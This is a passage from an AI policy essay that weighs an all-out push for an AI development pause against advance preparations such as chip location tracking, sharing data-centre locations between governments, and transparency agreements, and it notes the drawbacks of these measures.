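A failed campaign can also strengthen its opponents. California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 investors and executives in the industry backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. But California passed a narrower law that year. These examples are not conclusive, but they suggest that a failed or weak attempt often sets a campaign back without preventing later success.

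If warning signs are right only 17% of the time, an all-out attempt at a pause is worthwhile only if success would do nearly five times as much good as a mistimed attempt would do harm. People who think AI could kill everyone will easily conclude that it would, but those who expect smaller dangers should wait for better evidence.

Preparation passes the test more easily because it requires less and remains useful after a false alarm. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but according to The Decoder he signed the July employees' letter because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Barnett's paper gives a concrete reason to prefer a planned approach. If governments have no monitoring they trust when they decide to pause, they may have to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. Hospitals and businesses would then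 lose the models they already use, and a pause that could have been tolerable might last only days.

Several preparations don't require anyone to decide on a pause. Barnett recommends building location tracking into new chips and selling small buyers remote access instead of chips. He also wants the US and Chinese governments to tell each other where their main data centres are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which governments could start before they were willing to accept its full restrictions. These measures would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI or make developers use particular safety methods.

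These preparations have drawbacks. Location tracking could put foreign buyers off American chips, and a government could misuse the power to stop a company's work. Some of the preparation could wait until a crisis, since lawyers can draft a halt order in a few days, but officials couldn't then register chips that buyers had already hidden.
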